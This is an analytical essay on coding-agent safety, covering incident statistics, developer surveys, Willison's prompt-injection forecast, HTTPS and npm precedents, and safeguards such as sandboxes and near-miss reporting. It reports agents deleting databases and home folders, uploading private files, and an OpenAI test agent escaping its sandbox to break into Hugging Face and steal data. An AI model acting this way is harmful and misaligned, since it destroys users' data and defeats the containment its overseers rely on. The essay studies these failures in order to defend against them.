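### Why the lists give no rate

Public lists don't provide enough information to calculate the rate of serious losses per agent session. They include only the losses that became public, and no tool maker publishes a matching count of sessions.

Suppose developers publicly reported 20 serious losses in a year. The true rate would depend on how many losses went unreported and how many sessions everyone ran:

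| Share of losses that become public | Rate if there were 100 million sessions | Rate if there were 1 billion sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little could be learned from 20 reports. At five sessions per working day, a developer would expect a serious loss about every four years at the highest rate in the table and every 4,000 years at the lowest. The highest rate would justify a good deal of effort to prevent such losses, and the lowest almost none.

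A longer list of incidents does not solve this. If a catalogue grew from 20 cases to 40 in a year, agents might have become more dangerous, twice as many people might have used them, or journalists might have become more interested. Agent use did roughly double in about a year, so one would expect reports to double if the risk per session had not changed.

The lists also can't show which permission setting is safest. If 30 of 40 victims had used bypass mode, and it also accounted for three-quarters of all sessions, it would be no more dangerous than the alternatives. Few accounts name the setting, so even the number of victims who used bypass mode is unknown.

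The accounts can show that certain kinds of damage are possible. One confirmed case is enough to prove that an agent can find a forgotten token and use it to delete a company's data. Developers can check their own machines for the same weakness even if they don't know how common such losses are.

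## Do reports of incidents make developers more careful?

A developer who reads that an agent used a forgotten token to delete a company's database could search their own machine for tokens, start reading prompts again or set up a sandbox. Or they could decide the victim was foolish and change nothing. The survey by Wu and colleagues seems to offer the only direct comparison so far, and it found that developers who knew of incidents were less careful than those who didn't. Studies of ordinary computer users suggest that incidents lead some people to act, but most do little even after a breach at a site where they have an account.

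### Developers who know of incidents

Wu and colleagues asked respondents whether they knew of security or privacy incidents, or "concerning practices", involving agents. They compared the answers with how often respondents approved actions without close review.

| | Often approved some type of action without close review | Did not | Share who did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew of an incident or concerning practice | 103 | 44 | 70% |
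| Reported none | 20 | 26 | 43% |

The odds of often approving something unread were 103 to 44 (about 2.3) in the first group and 20 to 26 (about 0.8) in the second. The odds ratio is therefore about 3, or 3.02 by the researchers' more exact method. The first group was only about 1.6 times as likely to often approve something unread, not three times, because the shares were 70 percent and 43 percent.

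The estimate is imprecise because the second group had only 46 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.46 to 6.38. Even the bottom of that range would mean the better-informed developers were less careful, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The same pattern appeared in 26 of 56 narrower comparisons, each between an answer about incidents and a type of action.

Wu and colleagues suspected that people who use agents more both hear of more incidents and approve more actions unread. They therefore repeated the comparison with a logistic regression, which estimated the odds ratio among developers who were alike in how often they used agents, how long they had used them, and how the researchers had recruited them. The odds ratio fell only to 2.76, with an interval from 1.32 to 5.78.

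### Why might informed developers be less careful?

The adjustment accounts for differences in use only as far as the questionnaire captured them. Half the respondents used agents daily, but daily use could mean one short task or several agents running all day. The researchers did not measure workload, the type of task or the number of prompts, and any of these could affect both what developers hear about incidents and how they approve agents' actions.

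Heavier use could explain the whole gap only if it differed a lot between the groups. Suppose 90 percent of all-day agent users often approve something unread, compared with 30 percent of light users. To produce the observed 70 and 43 percent, about 67 percent of the informed developers would have to be all-day users, but only about 22 percent of the others. A difference that large seems unlikely after adjusting for frequency of use, though a smaller one could easily account for part of the gap.

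The wording of the question suggests another explanation. One of the concerning practices was agent-written code with passwords or keys left in it, which developers may discover in their own projects. Developers who let an agent act unchecked give it more chances to make such mistakes, so their loose habits could lead to awareness rather than result from it. Because the question combined incidents with concerning practices, the main comparison can't separate developers who read about a deleted database from those who found a password in their own code.

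Reports could also make people less careful. Every report is about somebody else, and the reader's own agent usually works normally the next day. After reading twenty reports, a developer may have learned mainly that incidents happen to other people, much as near misses can reassure those who escape harm. The survey can't confirm this, because Wu and colleagues questioned everyone only once and did not ask whether their habits had changed after they heard of an incident.

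Part of the gap may come from how developers report their behavior rather than how they behave. Those who follow security news may be more likely to notice and admit when they approve something without reading it. The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggested that some people misjudge how careful they are. If less informed developers overestimate their care more often, they would look more careful on a questionnaire than they are.

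Wu and colleagues did rule out some simpler problems. Leaving out the 12 respondents who rated all seven types of action identically made no difference, so the result does not seem to come from a tendency to give every question the same answer. The result was also similar among developers who rated all seven types, so it does not depend on some people having fewer types to report.

Heavier use and first-hand experience of problems probably explain much of the gap, so the survey doesn't show that reading about incidents makes developers careless. It does make a large benefit unlikely, because other factors would have to outweigh that benefit to produce the gap.

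Developers who worried more about the risks did not generally take stronger precautions either. In 11 of 72 comparisons, developers with greater concern were more likely to follow a privacy practice, such as removing sensitive details before giving the agent a task. But concern was not linked to the use of safeguards in any of 80 comparisons.

The habit of inspecting diffs, which show the lines of code the agent changed, was more closely related to careful approval. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Careful people may simply do both, but a developer can adopt the habit at any time, whether or not an incident has been in the news.

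### Harm to oneself

Research on passwords provides better evidence about timing, because some of it tracked what people did before and after an incident. *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used data from 249 volunteers who agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. From January 2017 to December 2018, software on the computers logged a scrambled version of every password the volunteers typed into Chrome and Firefox. During that time, nine websites where at least one volunteer had an account announced a breach.

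The breaches potentially affected 63 of the volunteers, 49 of whom had Yahoo accounts. They were slow to react:

| Time since the announcement | Had changed the password on that site |
| --- | --- |
| 1 month | 2 of 63 (3%) |
| 2 months | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 3 months | 8 of 63 (13%) |
| Any time in the study | 21 of 63 (33%) |

These figures don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, which is a big advantage over a survey. But the sample is small, so the 13 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 23 percent.

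The 33 percent may overstate the effect of the announcements. The volunteers changed passwords 3,041 times in two years across all the sites they used, so some of the 21 would probably have changed theirs anyway. But Bhagavatula and colleagues did not know which volunteers had heard about the breach. Those who hadn't could not have responded to it, so the rate among those who had was probably higher.

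Warning people individually may work better than a public announcement. Bhagavatula and colleagues cite a study in which participants received warnings about their own stolen logins, and 26 percent of the warnings led to a new password at least as strong as the old one. The two studies measured different things, so the 26 percent is not directly comparable with the 13 percent.

The 21 who did change a password mostly fixed only the immediate problem. They had an average of 30 similar passwords on other accounts, which an attacker could try next. Only 14 changed any of these within a month, and those 14 changed four on average. Twelve of the 21 also chose a new password that was no stronger than the old one.

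Developers may react to incidents in the same narrow way. After an agent misuses a token, a developer might cancel that token but leave ten others in old files. Another might start making backups after a deletion but keep running the agent in bypass mode.

The comparison has limits because people often see no harm from a stolen password, but they would quickly notice an empty home folder. Visible losses may well prompt a stronger reaction. A few victims have described what they did next, but nobody seems to have tracked how a group of developers behaved after an agent destroyed their data.

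### Harm to other people

The incidents most developers know about happened to strangers. For *A Typology of Perceived Triggers for End-User Security and Privacy Behaviors*, Das, Dabbish and Hong (2019) asked 852 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, about security changes they had made in the past six months. The respondents described 1,947 changes of four main kinds: updating a password, changing how they logged in to a device, removing an app for security reasons and adjusting Facebook's privacy settings. They could select more than one trigger for each change.

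The table gives several of the triggers as shares of all those that respondents selected:

| What came before the change | Password changes | Range across the four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A breach of their own security by a stranger | 9% | 5–9% |
| A breach of their own security by someone they knew | 4% | 4–6% |
| A news article | 13% | 11–15% |
| Advice from someone they knew | 9% | 9–16% |
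| Seeing other people do it | 7% | 7–14% |
| A prompt from the device or account | 22% | 9–22% |

For password changes, news articles and the respondents' own breaches each made up 13 percent of the triggers. Since far more people read about breaches than suffer one, equal shares imply that a breach of one's own is more effective per person. For example, if 900 people read about a breach, another 100 suffered one, and 13 in each group changed a password as a result, the rate would be 1.4 percent among the readers and 13 percent among the victims, which is nine times as high.

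The survey can't show what share of readers changed their behavior after reading an article, because Das and colleagues asked only about changes that people had made. The news category also included articles that simply recommended a good practice, so even the 13 percent figure overstates the role of incident reports. Still, the survey suggests that news leads some people to act, and nearly half of its respondents worked in computing, engineering or other technical jobs.

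There is less evidence about harm to an acquaintance. In the survey, breaches "from someone I know" were ones the acquaintance caused, not suffered. The closest category is advice, since some of the people who gave it may have recently been victims. A friend's breach does seem to start conversations about security. For three of the four kinds of change, the other person's breach made up 11 or 12 percent of the reasons respondents gave for telling someone about the change.

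Such conversations can spread a precaution further. Das and colleagues report that people were four times as likely to share a change when another person had prompted it. A developer who works alone has no colleagues to tell them about a lost database, and may depend more on the news.

Much of the news concerns breaches at large companies, and a breach can affect people without their realizing it. After attackers stole data from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, Zou and colleagues studied how consumers saw the risk and whether they protected themselves. Bhagavatula and colleagues, summarizing this and a related study, report that people often underestimated the harm a breach could do them, and that their willingness to act depended partly on who gave the advice. The Equifax study's title quotes the phrase "I've got nothing to lose". A developer with only a hobby project might say the same,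 even if their laptop also holds a login for work.

If news of incidents strongly affected developers, Anthropic's usage data should show some change after the PocketOS deletion. The story went viral in late April 2026, but the company's published approval rate was higher in August than in March, and hand-written allow rules were still becoming more common in June. Both trends have other possible causes, and a brief dip in May would not appear in either figure. Anthropic could compare daily approval rates in the weeks before and after the story, which would be a much better test than asking developers what they remember.

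### Willison's forecast

Perhaps the incidents so far were too small to change developers' habits, and they will react only to a disaster on the scale of Challenger. Willison predicted one in January 2026. *Predictions 2026!!* (2026), from the podcast Oxide and Friends, lists "our own challenger disaster with respect to coding agent security" among his one-year predictions.

His reasoning relied on the drift Rehberger had described, but he admitted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that every six months he had been predicting a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and "every six months it doesn't happen".

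The wording of Willison's January forecast left some doubt about what would count as the disaster he predicted. He mentioned his own computer not getting wiped, which suggests an accident, but he also called the forecast the latest version of his prediction about prompt injection. In September, *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) described the predicted disaster more specifically, as hijacked coding agents causing real-world economic damage.

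By that description, an attacker would have to hijack coding agents that people were using, and the attack would have to do serious economic damage and make headlines by early January 2027. To resemble Challenger as Vaughan explained it, the disaster would also have to result from a risky practice that users had come to accept. A hijacking that succeeded despite sensible precautions would not be a case of normalization of deviance, even if it did as much damage.

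### Did anything in 2026 qualify?

Besides the PocketOS deletion, three events in July 2026 come closest.

| Event | Did an attacker hijack a coding agent? | Known damage | Did a user's accepted habit contribute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS deletion | No | Bookings disrupted until the host recovered the data | Partly |
| Deletions by Codex | No | Individual users' files | Usually |
| Uploads by Grok Build | No | Private files sent to the tool's maker | Perhaps |
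| Hugging Face intrusion | No | Stolen data and a break-in at a company | No |

The Codex deletions fit the idea of drifting habits best. Willison (2026), in *257 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. These users had removed protections that might have saved their files, but the losses were scattered and involved no attacker.

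Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, could upload the entire folder in which a user started it to xAI's cloud storage. One user started it in their home folder and watched it upload login keys, a password database and family photos. xAI turned off the uploads and, after users reacted angrily, promised to delete the data and published the tool's code. Running a new agent in a home folder may well be a careless habit, but xAI had designed the tool to send the files, and no financial loss seems to have followed.

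The most dramatic incident was the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a program it was allowed to use for downloading software packages. It took over a computing environment at another company and attacked Hugging Face from there. Inside Hugging Face's systems, it broke out of a container, stole a login token, explored the internal network and copied data.

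The attack lasted five days and ended on 13 July. Hugging Face first wrote about it on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July.

This was a serious security failure, but it doesn't fulfill the forecast. The attack began in a laboratory's test, not on the computer of a developer who had stopped reading prompts, and no outsider had hijacked the agent. It would have made no difference if developers had read prompts more carefully at home. Willison calls it an accidental cyberattack, but he did not count it either. It had already happened when he judged in September that his predicted disaster "hasn't really played out".

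The intrusion does show individual developers that even a sandbox can fail. An agent doing routine work is much less likely to look for a way out than one OpenAI was testing. Still, a developer who uses a sandbox has good reason to keep valuable logins out of the agent's reach as well.

Willison's view had not changed two months later. His index to an interview recorded in mid-November, *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026), lists one topic as "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection". No publicly known event seems to have met his description by early December, so the forecast will fail unless one does in the last few weeks of the year.

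### What does a quiet year prove?

According to Rachitsky's (2026) description of the episode *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*, Willison now thinks prompt injection may be solved, which he had believed impossible. In August, when Anthropic published the tests behind its new default, he was still doubtful, though he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" about the disaster by the end of the year.

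A year without a disaster is evidence against high estimates of the yearly risk, but it barely helps distinguish between low ones. Suppose someone starts out thinking the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 10 percent or 60 percent. After one quiet year, the probability that it is 10 percent rises from 50 to 69 percent, and after three it reaches 92 percent. If the choice is instead between 2 percent and 10 percent, one quiet year raises the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 52 percent.

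The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but it has probably changed. Better models resist more attacks, but the number of people using agents has grown quickly, so attackers gain more from a method that works on all of them. Anyone at NASA who predicted disaster before each of the 24 shuttle flights that preceded Challenger's last would have been wrong every time, even though the O-ring fault was there from the start.

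Developers who have heard several predictions of an imminent disaster might start to ignore the next one, just as browser users learned to click past identity warnings that were usually false. Willison's openness about his failed predictions makes him more credible, but it also gives readers a reason to discount his warning. No one appears to have studied whether such failed forecasts make developers less careful.

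## Can norms tighten without a disaster?

Security norms have tightened before without a disaster on the scale of Challenger, as when websites adopted encryption and people who publish code packages adopted two-factor login. Both changes came with some harm, though, and most people switched only after somebody made the safer practice cheap or compulsory.

### Encrypting the web

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so others on the same network can't read or alter it. It dates from 1994, but for years many large sites used it only on the page where people typed their password. After login, the site recognized them by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sent unencrypted with every request. Anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the cookie and use the account. Krebs (2010) quotes a researcher at the security company McAfee as saying that people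 had been talking about this since at least 2003.

On 24 October 2010 two developers released Firesheep, a browser extension that made the attack easy (Prince, 2010, *Firefox Firesheep Extension Exposes Dangers of Lack of Encryption*). It let anyone find people on an open network who were logged in to sites such as Facebook or Amazon and impersonate them, according to Dark Reading's *Firesheep Exposes Need For Encryption*. In their talk *Firesheep* that December, Butler and Gallagher (2010) reported 919,997 downloads and said their motive was a problem "known and ignored by companies for years".

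Part of the reaction did nothing to fix the websites. Some news outlets told readers to avoid open Wi-Fi, another extension was designed to detect Firesheep, and antivirus companies began to target it.

Facebook began offering HTTPS for whole sessions on 26 January 2011, three months after the Firesheep demonstration. Willison (2011) quotes a report in The Atlantic that by 5 January "an entire country's worth of passwords" was being stolen in Tunisia, in the middle of an uprising. *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security* (Prince, 2011) reports that Facebook had already used HTTPS in its response there. It is therefore hard to say how far the demonstration prompted the wider change and how far the theft did. HTTPS was at first only an option in the advanced settings. Facebook made it the default in late 2012, starting in North America, according to Dark Reading's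 *Facebook Adopts Secure Web Pages By Default*.

Most of the web took longer. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 to 45 percent of Chrome page visits used HTTPS in 2015, nearly five years after Firesheep. By about 2020, the share was 95 to 99 percent.

The price of using HTTPS was one thing that changed in 2015. A site needs a certificate to use it, and certificates could cost hundreds of dollars a year. In September 2015 the non-profit service Let's Encrypt issued its first free certificate, using software that automated the process. The security researcher Helme reports that the share of encrypted page loads in Firefox had been growing by about one percentage point every four months, then began growing by about one point a month. The Internet Security Research Group (2025), which runs Let's Encrypt, says the global share rose from below 30 percent to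 around 80 percent in about five years. At the old pace, five years would have added 15 points.

Free certificates weren't the only cause of the difference. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues trace the whole campaign to public revelations of tampering and surveillance. They also list a small advantage in Google's search ranking, a US government requirement for federal sites, and browser warnings from early 2017 about typing passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. The digital rights group EFF, an early sponsor of Let's Encrypt, gave a similar list in 2016 and added that web servers had become more powerful.

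*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018) provides better evidence on price. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites in August 2017 and found that about 60 percent of the top 10,000 supported HTTPS, compared with 45 percent of the rest. Smaller sites were more likely to support it when it was inexpensive and when their hosting company set it up free and automatically. The age of a site made little difference. These are only correlations, but the owners of small sites resemble independent developers. Both have to learn about a precaution, decide it is worth the trouble and set it up alone, though a hosting company could spare site owners all three steps.

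The best-known browser label came after most top sites had adopted HTTPS. Chrome began marking every unencrypted page "not secure" in July 2018, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*. By then, Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS* had reported that 71 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37 a year earlier. However, Google had announced the label nearly two years ahead, so some sites may have switched to avoid it.

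Chrome's latest step, which Google scheduled for October 2026, is to warn users before they first open any public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw less than one such warning a week, and 95 percent of users saw fewer than three. In 2015, the same warning could have appeared on more than half of all page visits, and people would presumably have learned to click past it. Google could add the warning only because nearly all page visits had since become secure enough not to trigger it. Coding agents, by contrast, began by asking for approval before almost every action.

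### Two-factor login for package maintainers

In 2017 npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, began offering two-factor login, which requires a code as well as a password. In July 2018 an attacker took over the npm account of a maintainer of ESLint, a popular tool for checking code, and published a version that stole other developers' npm logins. The maintainer had reused a password and not turned on two-factor login.

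That incident was widely known among JavaScript developers, but few seem to have acted on it. In May 2022 GitHub, which owns npm, said that only 6.44 percent of npm users and 16.5 percent of active GitHub users used two-factor login.

Two-factor login spread much faster once GitHub required it. In October and November 2021 attackers hijacked three more packages, ua-parser-js, coa and rc, each with millions of downloads a week. Later that November GitHub announced that it would require two-factor login for maintainers of important packages. It started in February 2022 with the 100 packages most relied on by other packages. In May 2022 it said that everyone who contributed code on GitHub would need two-factor login by the end of 2023. GitHub reported in April 2024 that nearly 95 percent of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had complied. The earlier percentages cover all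 active users, so the comparison is rough, but the difference between the groups can't alone explain a gap this wide.

The hijacks continued despite two-factor login. In September 2025 an attacker used a fake npm page to steal a password and login code from the maintainer of chalk and debug, two very popular packages, and then published infected versions.

### What did the work?

| | Web encryption | Two-factor login |
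| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Password theft in Tunisia and news of mass surveillance came before most of the growth | Hijacks in 2018 and 2021 came before the mandate |
| Public demonstration | Firesheep embarrassed large sites, but most others did not follow for years | None of comparable fame |
| Lower cost | Growth sped up about fourfold once certificates were free | Little left to cut, since it was already free |
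| Compulsion | A rule for US federal sites, and pressure from browsers | Nearly 95 percent compliance among those required |

In both cases, a few powerful organizations seem to have responded to harm more than individuals did. Decisions by Facebook, the browser makers and GitHub then changed what millions of people did, though web users hardly had to change their habits.

For coding agents, the organizations in that position are the tool makers, though their users can more easily avoid an unpopular change. JavaScript developers can't easily leave npm, so GitHub could impose an unpopular step without losing many users. But someone annoyed by a strict coding agent can install a competitor's in a few minutes, or use an app that removes the restriction. A tool maker that tightens its defaults when its competitors don't therefore risks losing the users who most need the stricter defaults, unless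 the safer setting is also more convenient.

It may be easier to copy GitHub's decision to start with the maintainers whose mistakes could hurt the most people. The registries could similarly ask for stricter safeguards when an agent publishes a new version of a popular package, and leave hobby projects alone.

### Sandboxes and undo

A sandbox that is on by default is the closest equivalent to a free, automatic certificate. It protects developers who never think about it, and it reduces approval prompts because most of an agent's actions can stay inside it.

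Some of an agent's actions can't run in a sandbox without exceptions to its restrictions. Each exception lets some of the danger back in, and developers who find exceptions tedious to set up may turn the whole sandbox off. Website certificates became common when hosting companies took over the setup, but many projects still have no equivalent for sandboxes, so the developer has to work out which sites and folders the agent needs.

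Being able to undo an agent's actions helps even if the agent was allowed to act and nobody was watching. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours. Wu and colleagues recommend checkpoints and rollback for all of an agent's actions, not just its changes to code, so that developers don't have to catch every problem beforehand. An agent could also make a copy before any deletion. That would have saved the files in most of the deletions developers have described publicly, provided the agent couldn't reach the copy.

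Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners already consider whether an action can be undone when deciding whether to permit it. They suggest that prompts should state this and explain how to recover. Prompts for actions that can't be undone could then carry a stronger warning, which would make them look different from routine ones. That difference slowed habituation in the experiments by Vance and colleagues.

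Backups and delays deal only with deletions, so a developer also needs a sandbox with restricted network access to prevent leaks.

### Fewer, larger decisions

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. At first glance, this suggests that people pay attention when the question is worth their time.

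The two rates measure different things, though. A developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or based on a misunderstanding of the task, which has nothing to do with safety. Sessions also have many more requests than plans. With one plan and 13 requests, users would on average refuse as many requests as plans (13 × 3 percent is 39 percent), and long sessions have far more than 13 requests. A proper test would be to hide something dangerous in a plan and count how many people notice, as Anthropic did with single commands, but nobody seems to have published one.

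A plan also can't include actions that result from something the agent encounters later. The PocketOS agent decided to delete a storage volume only after it ran into a login problem, and prompt injection reaches an agent after the work has begun. Approving a plan protects the developer from such surprises only if the tool then keeps the agent to the plan.

Developers seem to want to make more than one decision about an agent's actions, but not hundreds. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to check in when the instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at chosen points during a task to confirming only at the end. Developers would probably give more attention to a few well-placed questions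 than to a constant stream, but it is still unknown how many dangerous actions they would catch this way.

### Rules written in advance

Another proposal is to let people decide once, in calm conditions, what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 participants who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them.

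One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts | Overreach approved when prompted |
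| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| AI model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything and 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

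The reason is that participants rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually said yes when asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group by hand. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private data, which would have been the right rule because no task required any. They could not have known in advance that the tasks wouldn't need it, and keeping the choice open must have seemed prudent.

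It is less clear why this group approved more often than the others when prompted. Perhaps having written rules made people feel they had already been careful. The comparison is also uneven because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, so the answers came disproportionately from more permissive participants.

The second group's result also gives some support to auto mode's practice of blocking risky actions instead of asking the user about each one. The AI model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with three actions that the tasks required, and the participants let almost half of the overreach through. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the three required actions.

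Developers might do better than these participants, who had no real money or data at stake. Some of the overreach was also mild. In the group that approved everything, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan added people to the rules group later, but the result was similar without them.

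Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt any remedy that ends in another prompt. A rule protects a developer only if it leaves the developer nothing to approve, for instance by denying the agent any access to the live database. Anthropic's auto mode has one such rule. The second model is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a developer who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

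### What would developers accept?

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers:

| What the answer asked for | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Reliable: gets the work right and checks it | 66% |
| Observable: shows what it does and why | 35% |
| Bounded: stays within permissions and other limits | 34% |
| Reversible: its mistakes can be contained or undone | 19% |

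Respondents could ask for several of these, and 59 percent asked for at least one of the last three. One developer essentially described a sandbox, wanting to decide what the agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action".

Among the 90 developers who answered both questions, 32 percent mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12 percent did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Reliability came up about equally often in both. Developers apparently think of limits mainly when asked to consider handing over control, so a tool maker that only collects feature requests might underestimate the demand for limits.

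These answers are encouraging because they show that many developers would welcome safeguards that don't interrupt them. However, developers who had already granted agents more autonomy did not report more safeguards, so developers do not enforce these conditions in practice.

If tool makers do provide these safeguards, developers say they would respond by granting agents more autonomy, which would offset part of the safety gained. That may be acceptable with a good sandbox, but not if an undo feature that covers only files led people to give an agent their production logins.

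### Who would collect the near misses?

Barkett and colleagues point out that the full evidence of normalization of deviance exists only after it has led to a failure. Before then, near misses are the best evidence available, but someone has to collect them. The researchers recommend that AI companies use a system modeled on the one in American aviation, where people report problems anonymously and without blame so that others can learn from them.

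The aviation reporting system came out of a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Pilots had been reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that could punish them, so since 1976 NASA has served as a neutral party that collects confidential reports on the FAA's behalf and removes the names. The FAA offers limited protection from penalties to pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

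Independent developers are in the same position as those two airlines, but split into thousands of separate crews. The aviation system works because it offers people protection from punishment in return for a report. No regulator licenses developers, so nobody can offer them the same protection. They fear losing clients or being criticized online about backups. Anonymity would help with that, but it would not give a busy person a reason to write the report.

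The tool could do most of the writing. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code already has a record of something that might have gone wrong. Anthropic says about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included such a block over several months. Many of these must be false alarms, but a developer could mark the real ones with a click. The tool would have to strip out code and secrets first.

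Near-miss reports would be useful even if developers submitted few of them. In the earlier example, a developer could expect about seven near misses in 750 sessions. If 1,000 such developers reported only 2 percent of theirs, there would be about 140 cases to learn from. Researchers couldn't calculate a near-miss rate from these reports without a count of sessions.

Each tool maker could most easily run such a reporting system for its own users, but it would then decide which of its own product's failures to publish, and users of other tools might not hear about them. A government agency would be more independent, but developers live in many countries and some would hesitate to report to one. A non-profit with several sponsors looks more promising. Let's Encrypt is a precedent. Mozilla, EFF, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust backed it at the start, and it served millions of site owners with no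 common employer. Unlike a reporting system, though, it gave everyone who used it an immediate benefit, a certificate.

The equivalent here could be a warning sent to the developers it concerns. If one person reports that an agent followed a Windows junction out of a project folder, the tool could alert others whose projects contain junctions. Some evidence suggests that direct warnings work. After the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, researchers notified some of the affected sites. According to Mirian and colleagues, the notified sites patched their servers 50 percent more than the others.
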